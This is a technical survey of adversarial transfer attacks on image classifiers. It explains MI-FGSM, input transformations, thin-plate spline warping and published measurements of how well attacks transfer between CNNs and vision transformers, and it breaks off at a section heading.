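# Image warping and the transfer of adversarial attacks between CNNs and transformers

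## How a transfer attack works and what it means to warp an image

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a neural network misclassifies it, though a person still recognises it easily. The alteration is usually a faint pattern of pixel changes across the whole image. A pattern computed on one network often fools others, including networks whose internals the attacker has never inspected, and an attack that relies on this is called a transfer attack. Transfer works fairly well between networks of similar design, but much worse between the two main designs for image classification, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers. One proposed remedy is to warp the image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, while computing the attack. In an older line of research, the warped image is itself the adversarial example.

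Researchers build such attacks largely to measure robustness. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that an attack can expose a model's weakness before the model goes into use.

### Models, access and measures of success

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $f$ a classifier. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces an image $x^{adv}$ close to $x$ for which $f(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only if $f$ returns the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

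An attacker with white-box access to a model knows its architecture, learned weights and gradients, while one with black-box access sees at most its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks into those that use the target's output scores, those that use only its final label, and transfer attacks, which don't query the target while computing the adversarial image. A transfer attacker computes the image on a surrogate model, to which they have white-box access, and submits it to the target model (many papers say "victim model"). Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning similar boundaries between classes around a given image, so that a change that crosses one model's boundary tends to cross the others'. If this is right, attacks should transfer less well between networks that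 are less alike.

Most transfer papers count $x^{adv}$ as close to $x$ if no pixel value changes by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, or $\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The usual budget is 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. Papers that rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 write it as 16/255. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so an attack may change every one by the full 16.

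Papers report the success of an attack in two ways. Wang and colleagues use the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the target misclassifies. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports remaining accuracy, which is the share that the target still classifies correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The two add up to 100% for the same images, so a remaining accuracy of 30% is a success rate of 70%.

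Converting accuracy into a success rate counts the target's mistakes on clean images as successful attacks. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 classified 88.7% of the unaltered images correctly, so an attack that changed nothing would have had a success rate of 11.3%. For CaiT-S-24, another of their targets, the rate would have been 2.8%. Small differences in success between targets may therefore come from the clean error alone, unless the experimenters first remove the images that the target already gets wrong.

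### CNNs and vision transformers

A CNN slides small learned filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of texture, and uses the same weights at every position. Later layers apply filters to the responses of earlier ones, so the region that influences a single response grows with depth. Many CNNs also have pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in a small window. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, note that these windows are typically tiny (2 by 2, for instance), so a CNN becomes tolerant of shifted features only gradually, over many layers, and its intermediate responses still change under large transformations of the input. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are the CNNs used most often as surrogates in the warping experiments.

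A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector. ViT-B/16, a standard size of the original model (ViT), uses patches 16 pixels wide, which makes 196 patches from an image of 224 by 224. Each layer then updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, with weights that depend on their content. This operation, called attention, lets opposite corners of the image interact from the first layer on. The two families overlap somewhat, since Visformer, which papers usually class as a vision transformer, also contains convolutions. Lin and colleagues compared the families in what they call toy experiments. When they blurred more and more patches of an image, ResNet-50 lost accuracy quickly while DeiT-B, a transformer, held up. When they filled the whole image with copies of one small patch, ResNet-50 did better than DeiT-B.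 They conclude that both families rely mainly on global features but that CNNs often overfit to local patterns. One network per family is thin evidence, though it agrees with earlier work they cite, in which CNNs lean towards texture and vision transformers towards shape.

### The attack loop

Nearly all the attacks discussed in this literature are variations on one short loop. It starts from the loss $J(f(x), y)$, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one number per pixel value: how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, adding $\epsilon$ wherever the gradient is positive and subtracting $\epsilon$ wherever it is negative. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

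$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)) \,\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f$ is the surrogate, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each positive number with $+1$, each negative number with $-1$, and zero with 0. $\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original.

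With a budget of 16 and ten steps, the standard step is $\alpha = 16/10 = 1.6$. A pixel that starts at 120 rises to 136 if its gradient is positive at every step. If seven steps go up and three go down, it ends at $120 + 11.2 - 4.8 = 126.4$. It stays between 104 and 136 whatever the signs. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that whenever $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, every intermediate image stays within the budget, so clipping to the budget matters only for variants such as PGD (projected gradient descent), which starts from a random perturbation and leaves the step size free. An implementation still has to keep values between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 250 can gain only 5.

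I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate, but it transfers poorly. Dong and colleagues attribute this to greed: the loop follows whichever direction raises the surrogate's loss at the moment, gets stuck in a poor local maximum and "overfits" that one network. Their remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), keeps a running sum of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \,\}.$$

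The running sum $g$ starts at zero. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the sum carries over to the next step. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives I-FGSM, and Lin and colleagues use $\mu = 1$, which keeps the whole sum. The denominator is the gradient's $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dong and colleagues divide by it because the size of the gradient varies a lot between iterations, and a single large gradient could otherwise outweigh the others.

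The table below shows the effect of momentum on the same pixel, which starts at 120, using an invented sequence of ten gradient entries. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so after the division a typical entry is a few millionths. For simplicity, both methods use the same sequence, although in a real run the two images would become different and so would their gradients.

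| Step | Normalised gradient (millionths) | Pixel under I-FGSM | Running sum, $\mu = 1$ | Pixel under MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 121.6 | 3 | 121.6 |
| 2 | +2 | 123.2 | 5 | 123.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 121.6 | 4 | 124.8 |
| 4 | +2 | 123.2 | 6 | 126.4 |
| 5 | −2 | 121.6 | 4 | 128.0 |
| 6 | +1 | 123.2 | 5 | 129.6 |
| 7 | +3 | 124.8 | 8 | 131.2 |
| 8 | −1 | 123.2 | 7 | 132.8 |
| 9 | +2 | 124.8 | 9 | 134.4 |
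| 10 | −2 | 123.2 | 7 | 136.0 |

Under I-FGSM, the pixel moves up and down and ends 3.2 above where it began. Under MI-FGSM, the four negative gradients never outweigh the accumulated positive ones, so the pixel rises by the full amount the budget allows.

The gain is large, at least among CNNs. Dong and colleagues computed attacks on Inception-v3 and tried them on Inception-v4. FGSM fooled the target on 28.2% of images, I-FGSM on 22.8% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. On the surrogate itself, the figures were 72.3%, 100% and 100%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM roughly doubled transfer without reducing white-box success, and MI-FGSM has since become the standard base to which researchers add other ideas. Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both run it with a budget of 16, ten iterations and a step of 1.6, so comparisons within each paper mostly test the added idea.

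### Transforming the input inside the loop

One family of such ideas changes the image just before the surrogate processes it. In each iteration the attacker makes a transformed copy $\mathcal{T}(x_t)$, computes the loss on the copy, and uses the resulting gradient to update the untransformed image. Usually the attacker makes several copies, with different random settings. One iteration then runs as follows:

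1. Draw $N$ random transformations $\mathcal{T}_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}_N$ and apply each to the current image $x_t$.
2. Feed each copy to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_t$, going back through the transformation.
3. Average the gradients: $\bar g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_t} J(f(\mathcal{T}_j(x_t)), y)$.
4. Put $\bar g$ in place of the plain gradient in the MI-FGSM update, take the step, and throw the copies away.

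Step 2 takes the gradient back through the transformation so that the attack adds its changes in the right places. Suppose $\mathcal{T}$ shifts the picture three pixels to the right. The surrogate's gradient then refers to the shifted picture, and the chain rule moves the gradient three pixels back to the left before the update. Because this step uses the chain rule, every transformation must be differentiable, or close to it.

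Published transformations include resizing and padding, shifting, scaling, masking parts of the picture and mixing in a second image. For any such transformation $\mathcal{T}$, a surrogate $f$ that receives $\mathcal{T}(x)$ behaves like a different network, $f \circ \mathcal{T}$, that receives $x$. A perturbation that raises the loss for many of these composite networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. Lin and colleagues describe this as simulating the decision space of similar architectures, but they argue that shifts and rescalings exploit properties of convolution and so imitate other CNNs much better than a transformer.

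The attack averages gradients over several transformed copies because the gradient from a single copy is noisy: a slightly different shift or bend would have given a different one. Wang and colleagues observe that transforming the input adds variance to the gradient and that accumulating over several copies reduces it. If the noise were independent between copies, averaging 15 gradients would shrink its standard deviation by a factor of about 3.9. Using 15 copies requires 15 gradient computations per iteration, or 150 in total, compared with 10 for plain MI-FGSM.

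Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the copies' gradients share. Every gradient comes from the same surrogate. If, for example, that surrogate is a CNN that relies on a texture none of the transformations disturbs, the average keeps that bias in full. Adding more copies does not help, but a different kind of transformation might.

### Displacement fields and bilinear sampling

A warp changes where things are in the picture and leaves their colours alone, apart from some blending between neighbours. One way to write a warp down is a displacement field, a pair of numbers for every pixel. In the notation of Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, pixel $i$ of the output has coordinates $(u_i', v_i')$ and a flow vector $(\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$, and it takes its colour from the input image at

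$$(u_i, v_i) = (u_i' + \Delta u_i,\; v_i' + \Delta v_i).$$

The vector points from the output back into the input because tracing each output pixel backwards gives every one a value, as *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) explains. If each input pixel were pushed forward instead, some places in the output would receive several pixels and others none.

The traced location rarely falls exactly on a pixel. Suppose the output pixel at (12, 7) has the flow vector (−1.75, 0.5). Its colour must come from the input at (10.25, 7.5), a point between four pixels. Bilinear sampling takes a weighted average of those four, and the weight of a neighbour at $(m, n)$ is $(1 - |u - m|)(1 - |v - n|)$, so that nearer pixels count for more:

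| Neighbour | Weight | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 7) | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 100 |
| (11, 7) | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 140 |
| (10, 8) | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 60 |
| (11, 8) | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 220 |

The weights add up to 1, and with these example values the output pixel becomes 37.5 + 17.5 + 22.5 + 27.5 = 105.

Jaderberg and colleagues introduced this sampler into neural networks because gradients pass through it to both the input's pixel values and the sampling position. For the pixel values, if the loss rises by 1 for each unit of brightness in the output pixel, it rises by 0.375 for each unit at (10, 7), by 0.125 at (11, 7), and so on, matching the sampling weights. For the position, moving the sampling point to the right shifts weight from the left-hand column to the right-hand column, so in the example the output changes at a rate of 0.5 × (140 − 100) + 0.5 × (220 − 60) = 100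 grey levels per pixel of movement. This rate jumps when the point crosses onto a new set of neighbours, so strictly speaking these are sub-gradients, but this causes little trouble in practice. An attack can follow either gradient, and the two uses of warping differ in which one they follow.

### Thin-plate splines

A displacement field for a 224 by 224 image contains 100,352 numbers. If an attacker drew them all at random, neighbouring pixels would move in unrelated directions and the image would become noise. A thin-plate spline avoids this. The attacker chooses a few control points and sets how far each one moves, and a formula computes a smooth displacement everywhere else.

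The mathematics comes from *Principal Warps* (Bookstein, 1989), which sets out a way to describe how one biological shape deforms into another. Bookstein starts with a thin, flat sheet of steel, fixed at given heights at a few points. The sheet settles into the shape that needs the least bending. Its height at each point is used as the horizontal displacement there, and a second sheet gives the vertical displacement.

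For control points $p_1, \dots, p_M$, where $p_i = (x_i, y_i)$, each of the two displacement functions has the form

$$\Phi(x, y) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \, U(\|(x, y) - p_i\|), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r, \quad U(0) = 0.$$

The first three terms are the affine part. Between them, the affine parts of the two functions can shift, rotate, stretch or shear the picture as a whole, and they keep parallel lines parallel. The sum does the bending, with one copy of the kernel $U$ centred on each control point. (Bookstein's own kernel is $r^2 \log r^2$, twice as large, which only halves the weights $w_i$.) The weights have to satisfy three side conditions:

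$$\sum_i w_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i x_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i y_i = 0.$$

They prevent the kernels, which grow without limit, from reproducing an affine map. The bending terms then level off far from the control points, and only the affine part keeps growing.

Let $v_i$ be the displacement that the attacker wants at $p_i$. Requiring $\Phi(p_i) = v_i$ at every control point, together with the side conditions, gives a linear system:

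$$\begin{pmatrix} K & P \\ P^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w \\ a \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} v \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$K$ is the $M \times M$ matrix with entries $K_{ij} = U(\|p_i - p_j\|)$, and row $i$ of $P$ is $(1, x_i, y_i)$. For nine control points, the full matrix is 12 by 12. This matrix depends only on the control points' starting positions, so a program can invert it once and reuse the inverse for both directions and every new set of displacements.

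Among all functions that pass through the required values, this solution has the smallest bending energy,

$$\iint \left( \frac{\partial^2 \Phi}{\partial x^2} \right)^2 + 2 \left( \frac{\partial^2 \Phi}{\partial x \, \partial y} \right)^2 + \left( \frac{\partial^2 \Phi}{\partial y^2} \right)^2 dx \, dy,$$

which adds up the squared curvature over the whole plane. It is zero only when every $w_i$ is zero, that is, for a purely affine map. Bookstein notes that a given difference in height costs far less energy between distant tacks than between close ones, so the measure is harshest on sharp local distortion.

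A small example from the same paper can be checked by hand. It has four control points at (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The first and third move down by 0.25 and the other two move up by 0.25, with no horizontal movement. With the kernel $r^2 \log r$, the weights are about −0.180, +0.180, −0.180 and +0.180, which satisfy all three side conditions, and the affine part of the displacement is zero. The centre of the square stays where it is. Halfway between the centre and the top point, at (0, 0.5), the spline moves the picture down by about 0.083, a third of the movement at the top point.

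Attacks commonly use a small regular grid with random movements. A 3 by 3 grid has nine control points that can each move in two directions, which gives 18 degrees of freedom instead of 100,352. Six of these are affine, meaning that they shift, turn, stretch or shear the whole image, and the other 12 bend it. If the movements are independent random draws of equal spread, on average a third of their squared size goes into the affine part, so a "random bend" of this kind is always partly a global transformation. DeCoWA, the warping attack of Lin and colleagues, uses nine control points. A finer grid allows more local bends. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) uses 5 by 5 points with Gaussian noise to produce many variants of a single image that all keep its meaning.

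A smooth warp can still be severe. The spline passes through whatever points the attacker specifies, and if two neighbouring points swap places, the image folds over itself. The attack therefore needs a deformation constraint, a rule that keeps the movements small or harmless, such as a limit on the random movements or a penalty on bending. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe such a penalty in *A robust and interpretable deep learning framework for multi-modal registration via keypoints*, a paper on aligning brain scans. Replacing $K$ with $K + \lambda I$ lets the spline miss its control points slightly in exchange for less bending, and as $\lambda$ grows, the warp approaches an affine map. They also point out that solving the system is differentiable. Gradients can therefore pass from the loss through the sampled pixels and the displacement field to the control points, so an attacker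 can adjust a warp by gradient steps as well as draw it at random.

### Two uses of a warp

An attacker can do two different things with all this. In the first, the warp is the perturbation. The attacker searches for a displacement field $\omega$ and sends the warped image to the target. Writing $W(x, \omega)$ for the image $x$ after the warp, and $S$ for the set of warps that the deformation constraint allows, the search is

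$$x^{adv} = W(x, \omega^*), \qquad \omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega \in S} \; J(f(W(x, \omega)), y).$$

*Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) uses this formulation and notes that such an attack changes pixel values only implicitly, through the movement. Xiao and colleagues build their adversarial flow fields on the same principle, but they penalize uneven movement instead of using a fixed set $S$.

In the second use, the warp is one of the input transformations inside the loop. The attacker searches for a change $\delta$ in pixel values and warps only the temporary copies:

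$$x^{adv} = x + \delta^*, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} J(f(W(x + \delta, \omega_j)), y).$$

The target model receives the original image, unwarped, plus a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 16. DeCoWA works this way, and Lin and colleagues explicitly distinguish their bounded perturbation from the unconstrained spatial perturbation of Xiao and colleagues.

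| | Warp as the perturbation | Warp inside the attack loop |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | the displacement field | pixel values |
| Gradient in the main update | towards sampling positions | towards pixel values |
| What the target receives | a bent image | an unbent image with small changes in value |
| What limits the final image | the deformation constraint | the perturbation budget |
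| Purpose of a deformation constraint | the result should look natural to people | the copy should still show the same object, so that its gradient is useful |

Nobody looks at the temporary copies (last row), so a warp inside the loop can be much stronger than one that must go unnoticed in a finished image.

The pixel budget and a limit on displacement also allow quite different images. If a pixel of 20 sits next to one of 220 at an edge, sampling half a pixel further towards the bright side turns the 20 into 120. That change of 100 is more than six times the usual budget, although a viewer would hardly notice that the edge had moved. Xiao and colleagues similarly observe that shifting a whole image by one pixel looks like no change but gives a large distance in pixel values. In a patch of evenly blue sky, a mild warp changes nothing because every pixel has neighbours of the same colour,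 while an attack on pixel values can still add a pattern with an amplitude of 16. Neither limit converts into the other, so the success rates of an adversarial warp and of an attack that warps its temporary copies are not on a common scale, even when both attacks use the same surrogate and target.

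## How well attacks cross between CNNs and transformers without help

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) measured how often an attack computed on one model (the surrogate) fools another (the target). They used seven models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs: three ViTs, two conventional ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs pretrained on a much larger dataset. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, so that errors on unattacked images wouldn't inflate the figures. They attacked the surrogate with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM at a budget of about 16 and kept the highest of the three success rates against the target. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that fooled the target, for the six models with ordinary input sizes.

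| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-R50 | BiT-R152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-R50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.9 | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 28.0 | – | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 24.4 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 | – |

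Mahmood and colleagues called the ViTs, the BiT models and the ResNets each a "model genus" and concluded that attacks mostly transfer within a genus and not between genera. Lin and colleagues later used the term to distinguish CNNs from transformers, but two of the three original genera are CNNs. The pattern fits the ViTs and the ResNets well but the BiT models badly. An attack from ResNet-50 fooled the smaller BiT model on 55.3% of images, while an attack from the larger BiT model fooled it on only 28.0%. Mahmood and colleagues mention the weak transfer between the BiT models and say the trend is not an absolute rule.

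The third ViT, a ViT-L/16 that takes images 512 pixels wide instead of 224, is another awkward case. Attacks from it fooled ViT-B/16 on 28.0% of images and ResNet-50 on 28.4%, so a change of input size (possibly through the resizing of the adversarial image) was enough to make attacks transfer no better to another ViT than to a CNN.

Transfer rates are low even though ViTs are easy to fool with white-box access, where PGD and MI-FGSM each reduced all seven ImageNet models to 0% accuracy. Perturbations that fool both kinds of network also exist within the budget, but the gradient of a single network rarely leads to them. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ViT and a BiT model together by adding their gradients, with the ViT's weighted by its attention. They succeeded 91.8% of the time against a defence that picks one of the two models at random for each image, so the same adversarial image must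 have fooled both models in roughly five cases out of six, or more.

### Which direction is harder

In the table, ResNet attacks fooled the ViTs on 19 to 26% of images, and ViT attacks fooled the ResNets on 40 to 44%. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also reports that FGSM attacks transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports the same for two black-box attacks, so the asymmetry is probably not an artefact of how gradients flow through a transformer.

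Large ViTs are rather poor surrogates given how accurate they are. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) examines whether this is due to their features or to the attack. The standard attack uses only the network's final output. An attack that also used the class tokens (the vectors from which a ViT makes its classification) of every earlier block transferred much better, so the standard attack caused at least part of the weakness.

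### The gap in current measurements

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives a more recent baseline, but only for the harder direction, from CNN to transformer. Plain MI-FGSM run on ResNet-50 fooled the CNNs VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 on 57.9, 53.4 and 37.4% of images, an average of 49.6%. It fooled the transformers ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin on 14.5, 22.5, 26.2 and 28.1%, an average of 22.8%, or roughly half the rate for CNNs.

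Individual targets vary a lot around these averages. The rate for Inception-v3 is only 9 points above Swin's but 20 points below VGG-16's, so the gap among the three CNNs is wider than the gap between the hardest CNN to fool and the easiest transformer. The rates also include images that each target misclassifies without any attack.

Without momentum, the two averages were 29.3% and 12.3%. Momentum widened the gap from 17 to 27 percentage points, but the ratio between the families changed little, from 2.4 to 2.2. Whether a later method closes the gap can therefore depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. A method that multiplies both averages by the same factor improves transfer in general, even if the transformer average rises a lot.

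A very different kind of attack leaves an even larger gap. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) train a separate network to produce perturbations meant to disrupt a single channel of the surrogate, VGG-16. At a budget of 10, their attack changed the predictions of 16 CNNs on 84.0% of images and those of seven transformers on 25.0%. Some of the difference may come from how they selected the network, since they trained many and ranked them by success on DenseNet121, another CNN. But even when they allowed forty attempts per image and counted any success, the figure was only 53.5% for transformers, against 96.2% for CNNs.

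### Proposed causes

The best-known explanation is that CNNs recognise texture and transformers recognise shape. The evidence about CNNs comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. Training the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of random paintings replace the original textures raised its figure to 81%.

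The retraining result is hard to explain by architecture, because the convolutions stayed the same while the texture bias reversed. The experiment also includes no transformer and no transfer attack, so any link from texture bias to poor transfer is inferred from the two occurring together.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that CNNs have a texture bias at all. In the images used by Geirhos and colleagues, the texture also fills the background and includes pieces of contour, which favours answers based on texture. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. With a modern training recipe,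 the same architecture kept 62% after the shuffle. They conclude that older CNNs depend on local shape and that better training, or a newer architecture, largely removes this dependence.

The disagreement matters for warping because a mild warp bends contours but leaves textures such as fur recognizable. Warping a CNN surrogate's input should therefore disrupt overfitting to local shape much more than overfitting to texture.

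A second explanation concerns spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine detail such as grain and sharp edges, and low frequencies are broad gradations. Park and Kim found that convolution acts as a high-pass filter and self-attention as a low-pass filter. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites this result as a reason to expect different vulnerabilities. On this view, much of an attack computed on a CNN is fine detail that a transformer averages away, while an attack computed on a transformer contains coarser patterns that a CNN still responds to.

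*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* suggests that attacks transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than the reverse because ViTs rely less on high-frequency patterns. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* splits perturbations into frequency components and suggests that they may mostly affect local features, to which ViTs are less sensitive. Both arguments rest on correlation. To test for causation, one could filter the fine detail out of a fixed set of CNN perturbations, restore their original strength and see whether more of them fool a transformer.

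The third explanation is that the two families build different internal representations. According to Hwang and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues compared networks layer by layer and found differences between layers, training methods and architectures. This evidence about transfer is also correlational, since two networks can represent an image differently and still share a weakness. The representations also differed between training methods, not just between architectures.

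### Architecture or training

Hwang and colleagues turned the problem round and used transfer itself to measure how similar two networks are. For models $A$ and $B$, let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the adversarial images computed on each, and let $X_{AB}$ be the set of images that both classify correctly. Their score, similarity by attack transferability (SAT), is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\left\{ \varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|} \sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \big( \mathbb{1}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbb{1}[B(x_A) \neq y] \big) \right\}.$$

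The score is the logarithm of $\varepsilon_s$ plus the average success rate over the two directions, in per cent. The small constant $\varepsilon_s$ keeps the logarithm finite. If every attack transfers both ways, the score is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Averaging makes the score symmetric but hides any difference between the two directions.

They applied it to 69 ImageNet models with accuracies between 79 and 83%, using PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 8. For comparison, they also trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S repeatedly in different ways. In the table, the figure in brackets is a typical success rate, obtained by undoing the natural logarithm.

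| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimiser settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (average over the 69 models) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training. The order of the rows supports this, but the sizes of the differences support it less well. Changing only the training regime lowers ResNet-50's figure from 69% to 26%, about four-fifths of the way to the figure for different architectures. As they acknowledge, the last row also includes differences in training, because the 69 models were not all trained the same way. It also averages over all pairs, many of which are two CNNs or two transformers, so it does not measure the gap between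 the families.

They then asked which of 13 design features best predict the score. The basic type of network (CNN, transformer or a third type built from fully connected layers) was the best predictor, but the design of the input layer mattered about as much as the activation function or the presence of attention. When they sorted the models into ten clusters, ConvNeXt-T, a CNN that cuts its input into patches, was grouped with the transformer Swin-T. ViT-S with 16-pixel patches was grouped with other plain transformers and two fully connected networks, while ViT-B with 32-pixel patches was in a cluster that contains several CNNs. "CNN" and "transformer" are useful labels for the extremes, but an attack's success rate on ConvNeXt or Swin is weaker evidence about transfer between families than its success rate on ViT.

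Pretraining also complicates the comparison. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, attacks from ViT-B/32 fooled the two BiT models on 61 and 62% of images but the two conventional ResNets on only 19 and 20%. All four of these target models are CNNs, but the BiT models share the ViTs' pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, and the ResNets don't. Even between CNNs, attacks from the smaller BiT model fooled the ResNets on just 7 and 9% of images.

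Pretraining may not be what determines how well attacks transfer. Attacks from the smaller BiT model fooled the three pure ViTs on no more than 11% of the CIFAR-10 images, despite the shared pretraining. On ImageNet, the ViT attacks did no better against the BiT models than against the ResNets. The models also differ in size, and no experiment in this comparison varied one factor while holding the others constant.

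In *MIG-COW*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) claim more explicitly that functional similarity (how alike two models behave) matters more for transfer than shared structure. They attacked detectors of AI-generated faces and other images, using two CNNs as surrogates and a ViT-B/16 as one of the targets. Adding a surrogate with the same ViT-B/16 architecture lowered the success rate on that target from 3.50% to 1.50%. The added model had not been trained on the competition's images and recognised only about 70% of the fakes, whereas the target recognised nearly all of them.

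The result only weakly supports the general claim. On 1,403 images, successes fell from about 49 to about 21, and every attack in the comparison fooled the ViT target less than 4% of the time. The experiment suggests that a shared architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer well when one of the models performs badly. Testing the claim also requires a surrogate that behaves like the target but has a different architecture, and the experiment doesn't include one.

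Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has already altered, provides better evidence for the role of training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared surrogates trained with and without this method. Their attack accumulates gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, with a perturbation budget of 16. They tested attacks from four small surrogate architectures on eight larger target architectures. The averages below, calculated from their results for individual pairs, show the targets' remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

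| Direction | Pairs | Standard target: standard surrogate | Standard target: robust surrogate | Robust target: standard surrogate | Robust target: robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 21 | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| CNN to ViT | 3 | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| ViT to CNN | 7 | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| ViT to ViT | 1 | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |

Awad and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better from robust (adversarially trained) surrogates, whatever the architectures. This holds for all four combinations of CNN and ViT when the target is robust, but for only three when the target is standard, because the robust surrogate did worse from ViT to ViT. They treat that as a minor deviation, and it is hard to say more from a single pair of ViTs.

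The first two rows are the most relevant to the gap between CNNs and transformers. With standard CNN surrogates, the standard ViT target kept 25 points more accuracy than the CNN targets. With robust surrogates, the difference was 12.5 points. About 6 points of each difference reflect the ViT's higher accuracy on clean images. Training the surrogates differently, without changing their architecture or transforming the input, roughly halved the gap, though this estimate comes from only one ViT target.

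Awad and colleagues explain this by the image features the networks use. In their example, a robust DenseNet121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. That fits the idea that attacks cross families when they damage features that both families use, but a few attribution maps can't establish it. The standard models also came ready-made from a public library, while Awad and colleagues trained the robust ones themselves, so the two versions of an architecture may differ in more than whether they were trained on adversarial images.

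## Attacks in which the warp itself is the perturbation

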